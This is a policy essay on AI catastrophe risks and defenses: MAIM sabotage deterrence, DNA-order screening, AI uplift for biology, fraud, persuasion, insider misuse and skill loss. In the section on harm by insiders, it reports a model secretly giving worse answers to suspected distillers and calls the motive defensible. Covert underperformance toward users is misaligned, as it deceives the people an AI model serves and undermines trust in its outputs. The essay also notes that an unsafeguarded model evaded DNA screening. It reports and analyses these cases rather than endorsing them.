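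Hendrycks and colleagues propose a different basis for stability, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They think that a country with sole control of a superintelligence could invent weapons fast enough to overwhelm everyone else. For example, it might find every hidden nuclear submarine, leaving its rivals unable to retaliate. A country that lost control of such an AI would endanger the others too. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the threat of sabotage should deter countries from racing for dominance.

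The sabotage could start with hackers quietly spoiling a training run and escalate to missile strikes on a data center. The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed in return. MAIM differs in that it depends on attacking first rather than on retaliating.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this situation already exists, because AI projects are easy to sabotage, and that governments should make it more stable. They want states to agree on a ladder of responses, from mild to severe, so that each side can recognize a warning. They also want data centers built far from cities, and enough openness about them that no one attacks because of a rumor.

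### Would the threat work?

The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a rival would not believe a threat to attack its AI development. The attacker would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the rival's soil, which Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could do without nuclear weapons. Its leaders would also need better intelligence about the rival's progress than they are likely to have, and it is not obvious when they should act. With each side watching the other for signs of a breakthrough, a misreading could start a war.

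Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A frightened government with poor intelligence might attack anyway, so an agreed ladder of responses would make a mistake less likely. They also dispute that sabotage is hard. The largest data centers give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most AI laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

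Much of this disagreement is about what sabotage has to achieve. Lax security makes it plausible that sabotage could delay one project by six months. Destroying a country's whole AI industry, or stopping a determined rival for good, is much harder.

The historical record is mixed. In the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer the comparison with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China has hundreds.

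Hendrycks and Khoja propose a threshold called an "intelligence recursion", which begins when AI systems carry out research on the next generation of AI entirely by themselves. An outsider would find this hard to observe. Satellite images would not show whether a laboratory's staff carefully approve each experiment, in which case it has not crossed the threshold, or approve everything without reading it, in which case it arguably has. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, adds that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years.

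They also deny that deterrence needs an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat. This is a fair point about attacks, which the victim can usually see, but it is weaker for AI research, because a company might cross an unclear line without knowing it.

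Another objection, from the RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and colleagues, is that a country loses its AI project whether it gives up voluntarily or suffers sabotage, so it may as well try. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage stops the project, W the value of winning and C the cost of trying. Trying is worthwhile if

(1 − s) × W > C

If winning is worth ten times the cost, sabotage has to succeed more than 90% of the time to deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even if it didn't stop the race. A country that feared sabotage would have to spend money on security instead of research, and might avoid the riskiest methods. Its rivals could also escalate to more severe action, which this calculation leaves out.

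### Better security weakens the threat

MAIM works only if AI projects remain vulnerable. Suppose sabotage has a 95% chance of success, so the country above decides not to try. It could triple its spending to 3C to protect its data centers and cut that chance to 50%. Its expected gain would then be 5C, which is more than the 3C it would spend, so trying would be worthwhile. If the extra security cut the chance of sabotage only to 80%, the expected gain would be 2C, which is less than 3C, and the country would still be deterred.

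Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise countries not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite. Under his proposal, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would disperse, conceal and defend its own so that such an attack would fail. The AGI rideout plan conflicts with MAIM in the same way because it would also make the American AI industry more resilient.

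The better advice depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so neither side would face a single moment when it had to attack or lose. In that case, well-protected data centers would calm both sides. But if fully automated research gave one country an overwhelming lead within months, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, its rivals might see the same protection as the last preparation for dominance and attack before the data centers were secured.

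This conflict does not arise for most of the targets that containment aims to protect, since securing a water utility or a hospital does not hide an AI project. It does arise for AI companies, whose models criminals and terrorists would like to steal. Hendrycks and colleagues want those models protected from rogue actors, but security that keeps out a criminal gang also hinders Chinese spies, who under MAIM need to see how far an AI project has progressed and be able to disrupt it.

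Stronger computer security would also remove the mildest forms of sabotage first. A missile can still hit a laboratory that has excellent defenses against hackers. If a rival could no longer quietly spoil a training run, it would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing the laboratory.

A country could try to avoid this by keeping its models secret while letting rivals verify how many chips it has, where they are and how much power they use. That would reassure rivals about the size of a project without revealing the model. But it would require inspections, which the United States and China have not come close to accepting.

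## Which dangers remain when the critical systems are secure?

Securing power grids, payment systems and military networks would not stop an AI from helping someone release a virus, deceiving millions of people, or serving a government that turns it on its own citizens. Defenders can do the most about disease, although much of the protection does not exist yet. Defending potential targets helps much less when the danger comes from an AI's own developer or government, or from a weapon nobody has imagined.

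### Why people cannot be patched

A software company can copy one fix to a billion machines overnight, but a vaccine needs laboratory work, trials and factories, and then somebody has to inject each person, who may refuse. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a plan from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy institute, notes that the COVID-19 vaccination campaign was the fastest in history and still left low-income countries waiting more than two years for adequate coverage.

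A virus also spreads while defenders are working to stop it. The G7 countries hope one day to have a vaccine ready for a new disease within 100 days. If infections double every five days, one case becomes about a million in that time.

Biology gives defenders one advantage. SecureBio, a research organization that tests AI models for biological dangers, points out in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that an AI can attack a network directly, but causing an outbreak takes materials, equipment and physical work. SecureBio still thinks biology favors the attacker overall, because a pathogen copies itself once released.

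### How much does AI help with biological weapons?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, which took place in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease. Of the participants, 77 could use the leading AI models of the time and 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five without it.

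So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have helped a little, but it probably did not make novices several times more successful.

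The finding that LLMs did not uplift novices in the lab is weak reassurance about newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 are more accurate. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were already 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on computer-based biology tasks, which require no laboratory work. By June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four knowledge tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), though it still needed human judgment on open-ended work.

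Researchers disagree about how much protection inexperience gives. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. But *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), from MITテクノロジーレビュー, the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, reports that quite a few scientists consider the existing measures sufficient. Some of the latest tests cannot settle this because they involved no real laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial comparing how well the company's new model and Kimi K3 helped novices plan, but nobody tried out the plans. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra only simulated laboratory work, according to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

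Trained scientists may be a bigger worry than novices, since they need help with only a few steps. In September Anthropic disclosed five cases of scientists using Claude for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that the company blocked them without any law requiring it to. Nobody can block a scientist who uses a downloaded model.

### Screening orders for DNA

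Most ways of engineering a dangerous virus require synthetic DNA, which laboratories usually order from a supplier. Suppliers that screen orders check both the sequence and whether the customer is a legitimate researcher. The IFP plan's assessment, made with research partners, covered more than 200 places where defenders might intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as screening DNA orders. Only about 200 companies in the world make gene-length DNA. A third are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

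Many gene-synthesis suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), members of the industry's screening consortium account for most of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. But a dangerous buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, even a small one.

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy on screening DNA orders. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious ones. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals,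 though bills in both houses of Congress could extend screening to them. The Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), dates from January.

Dangerous buyers are much less likely to succeed when more suppliers screen orders. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, which is IFP's target for 2030, and each catches 90% of dangerous orders. Screening then has a 72% chance of catching a buyer who picks a supplier at random. If police stop half of the buyers it catches and the rest keep trying, a buyer has a 44% chance of eventually succeeding. If only 30% of suppliers screen, that chance is 84%. Reporting caught buyers to the police also matters, because if police stopped all of them, the 44% would fall to 28%.

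IFP's own model, which allows for buyers who can tell which suppliers don't screen, shows little benefit until coverage passes 50% to 60%. The model also relies on fear of getting caught. IFP compares screening to hidden tracking devices in cars, which sharply reduced thefts in some American cities even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is a little generous because a terrorist, unlike a car thief, may need to succeed only once.

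The policy has other gaps, several of which American biosecurity experts describe in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT objects that the policy exempts the shortest sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says that it applies only in the United States and does not cover DNA-making machines already in laboratories or ways of making a pathogen more dangerous without ordering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST, which has to verify the screening software, will get enough money to do so on time. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules, and Hopkins, in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), expects American rules to influence foreign suppliers that want American customers. IFP knows of at least one German supplier that has already upgraded its screening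 for this reason.

AI is weakening this barrier too. In SecureBio's tests, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards got past one commercial screening program on most attempts, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. The version with safeguards refused to try. The day after the White House announcement, Monrad and colleagues (2026) welcomed the policy in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, but warned that technical advances had left screening of gene-length orders insufficient on its own. The admission is notable because they work at Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA security and co-wrote IFP's plan. For now, one of the best defenses at the target works better when the models also have limits.

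### If a pathogen gets out

Once people are infected, defenders have to fall back on public health.

| Barrier | What it stops | Coverage in 2026 | Time to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early detection | Nothing by itself, but the response starts sooner | Patchy | Days to weeks after spread begins |
| Respirators | Most airborne infection of the wearer | Mainly health care and hazardous trades | Immediate, if people already have them |
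| Clean indoor air | Much airborne spread in shared rooms | Mainly hospitals and laboratories | Immediate once installed, but installation takes years |
| Stockpiled vaccines and drugs | Diseases that planners expected | A few diseases, mostly in rich countries | Days to weeks |
| New vaccines | Diseases that nobody expected | None until scientists develop them | Months to develop, years to reach everyone |

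Early detection gives the other measures more time. If infections double every five days, noticing a disease when one person in 100,000 has it, instead of one in 1,000, gains about 33 days. SecureBio has a program for finding unfamiliar pathogens before they spread widely, but few governments could rely on anything like it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) concludes that the American system, as now organized, cannot detect and respond to certain classes of threat. Atanda's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (2026) reports that border officers can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

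Respirators and clean air are the closest biological equivalent of disconnecting a pump controller from the internet. They block a route of infection, so they work against any airborne germ, including one that an AI has designed. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others. If filters and ventilation halved that number, and masks prevented a quarter of the remaining infections, each person would infect about 0.94 others and the outbreak would shrink. Neither measure would be enough alone, and both do much less against a disease that spreads through food, insects or touch.

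A reusable respirator costs about $30, so equipping 50 million essential workers would cost around $1.5 billion. A government could do it within a year or two, but refitting schools, offices and trains would take far longer. *Biosecurity Really* (2025), by Endy, Moront and colleagues at Stanford, argues that the technologies that increase the danger can also improve surveillance, vaccines and treatments. That is true, but designing a vaccine faster saves only part of the time, since factories and clinics still have to make and deliver it.

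With all these barriers in place, a country could probably survive most engineered diseases without collapsing. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) hope that such preparation would also discourage attacks, though someone who wants only to kill may not care whether society recovers. Until the barriers exist, restricting the most capable biological models would give governments time to buy respirators and close gaps in screening.

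### Deceiving the public

Fraud works even when computers are secure, because the victim is authorized to make the payment. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to thieves after a video call in which every other participant, including the chief financial officer, was a computer-generated fake.

Companies can protect payments by calling back on a number they already have, which the caller cannot fake, or by waiting before sending a large sum to a new account. Teaching people to spot fakes is a poor defense by comparison, since the fakes keep improving. British banks may hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours. Since October 2024 they have had to refund most customers who fall for a fraudulent transfer, which gives them a reason to hold such payments.

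Such checks don't have to be perfect. Suppose a gang's AI phones a million people at five cents a call and tricks one in 5,000 out of $1,000. The gang spends $50,000 and takes $200,000. If banks stop 80% of the payments, the gang takes only $40,000 and loses $10,000. Defending the target should therefore be enough to control most fraud, and it works whichever model the gang uses.

Political persuasion is harder to stop, because no one can delay it the way a bank can hold a payment for 72 hours. Paper ballots protect the count but not the voters' judgment. A control room can require five officials to agree, so persuading one isn't enough, but a close election can change hands when a small share of voters is persuaded. A result of 50.4% to 49.6% is reversed if one voter in 200 switches from the winner to the loser. A 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000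 people in Britain and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

Websites can limit fake accounts, and publishers can attach proof of where a recording came from. These measures work against impersonation, but they do not stop a tireless, well-informed AI system from arguing openly. A government that tried to filter out persuasive arguments would also do harm. Limits on models would not help much now, since anyone can already download a persuasive one, but they might help a great deal if a future model were far more persuasive than any person.

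### Harm by the people in charge

Security against outsiders does not stop misuse by the insiders who control a system. An AI's developer could secretly train it to favor the company's interests, and customers would struggle to detect this. Claude Fable 5 secretly gave worse answers to users suspected of training other models on its output, which was a mild example with a defensible motive.

A government could do more damage. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and sometimes those people refuse. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow planned to storm the Russian parliament, but elite units would not attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. Armed drones and administrative software would carry out such orders unless somebody had built them not to.

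The best available defense is to divide authority. Courts and legislatures can demand records, outside testers can search a model for hidden behavior, and an agency can use models from competing companies so that no single developer influences every decision. This could work reasonably well against a company, which is subject to a government, but much less well against a government that controls the courts and picks the testers.

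Limits on the models, such as training them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, would reduce this danger. But whoever controls the training can remove that refusal, so limits have to apply to the developer and the government too. Restricting powerful models to a few companies and agencies helps against terrorists but makes this danger worse.

### Dependence without an attack

People can also lose control of a service gradually, with no attacker involved. After doctors at four Polish clinics began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies, they found growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. This was not a controlled experiment, so something else may have contributed, but a decline is what one would expect if people stop practicing a skill.

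Regular practice without the AI is the obvious remedy. If AI makes a worker 30% more productive, working without it one day in ten gives up only about 2.3% of output. Competition makes even that small loss hard to sustain, because a company can produce more by skipping the practice. Regulators would therefore have to require it, as they require pilots to train for emergencies.

People can keep a skill through practice and still leave AI to set the goals. If a city has AI draft its budget every year, its officials may still be able to add up the figures, but none may be able to argue for a different plan. People come to depend on AI because it is useful, so making the models less capable would be a clumsy way to address this. Rules on which decisions a person has to make and explain would address it more directly.

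### Weapons that nobody has foreseen

Defenders protect against attacks they can imagine. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and less than seven years later a single bomb destroyed Hiroshima. A civil-defense planner in 1937 could not have prepared for such a bomb. If AI speeds up science, the time between a discovery and a weapon based on it may be much shorter.

One remaining danger is what Zelikow and colleagues call strategic surprise. They point out that inventions often become powerful in combination, as lasers and glass fibers did in communications, and that a technology's pioneers are often the most surprised by its uses. A hostile state might also develop its AI quite differently from private companies, so tests of commercial products could fail to show what that state's AI can do.

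The proposed coalition would build harmful models to study, which might reveal some surprises early. Defenses that don't depend on recognizing the weapon would reduce the harm from the surprises it misses. Air filters stop particles that no laboratory has identified, and stored food feeds people whatever interrupts deliveries. New weapons also need materials, buildings and tests, which intelligence agencies can watch for. But none of this helps against a weapon that works too quickly or too widely for anyone to recover. The only protection is to keep anyone from building it, which means limiting what the most advanced AI may research, and for whom.

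### Are there too many targets to defend?

One objection is that possible targets multiply faster than anyone can secure them. There are more connected cars, drones, household robots and laboratory machines every year. If 1,000 new kinds of target appear each year and defenders can secure 600, the number of unsecured kinds grows by 400 a year. Better AI may also turn things that once seemed harmless into weapons.

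The usual reply is that most of those targets could cause only local harm. If 20 of the 1,000 could contribute to a catastrophe, defenders who can secure 600 have more than enough capacity, as long as they secure those 20 first. DNA synthesis is the best example, because screening at about 200 companies helps protect eight billion people, whom we cannot immunize one by one. But advances in joining short pieces of DNA have now made the companies that produce those pieces worth securing too, and IFP estimates that there are up to five times as many of them.

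An attacker can also do great harm by hitting many small targets at once. The power grid of continental Europe keeps enough reserve to withstand the sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. A home car charger draws about seven kilowatts, so an attacker who switched some 430,000 of them at once could use up the whole reserve. Nobody can guard that many chargers individually, but a few companies control many of them remotely, and a rule that made each charger wait a random few minutes before acting on a mass command would make the change in demand more gradual.

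Protecting a few critical systems works when many targets depend on something that defenders can secure once, such as a supplier, a control center or a design standard. It does not help against persuasion, where each voter is a separate target, or against a government that misuses its own AI. It also requires defenders to know which systems to protect, and an unforeseen weapon would be dangerous because they would not have protected its target.
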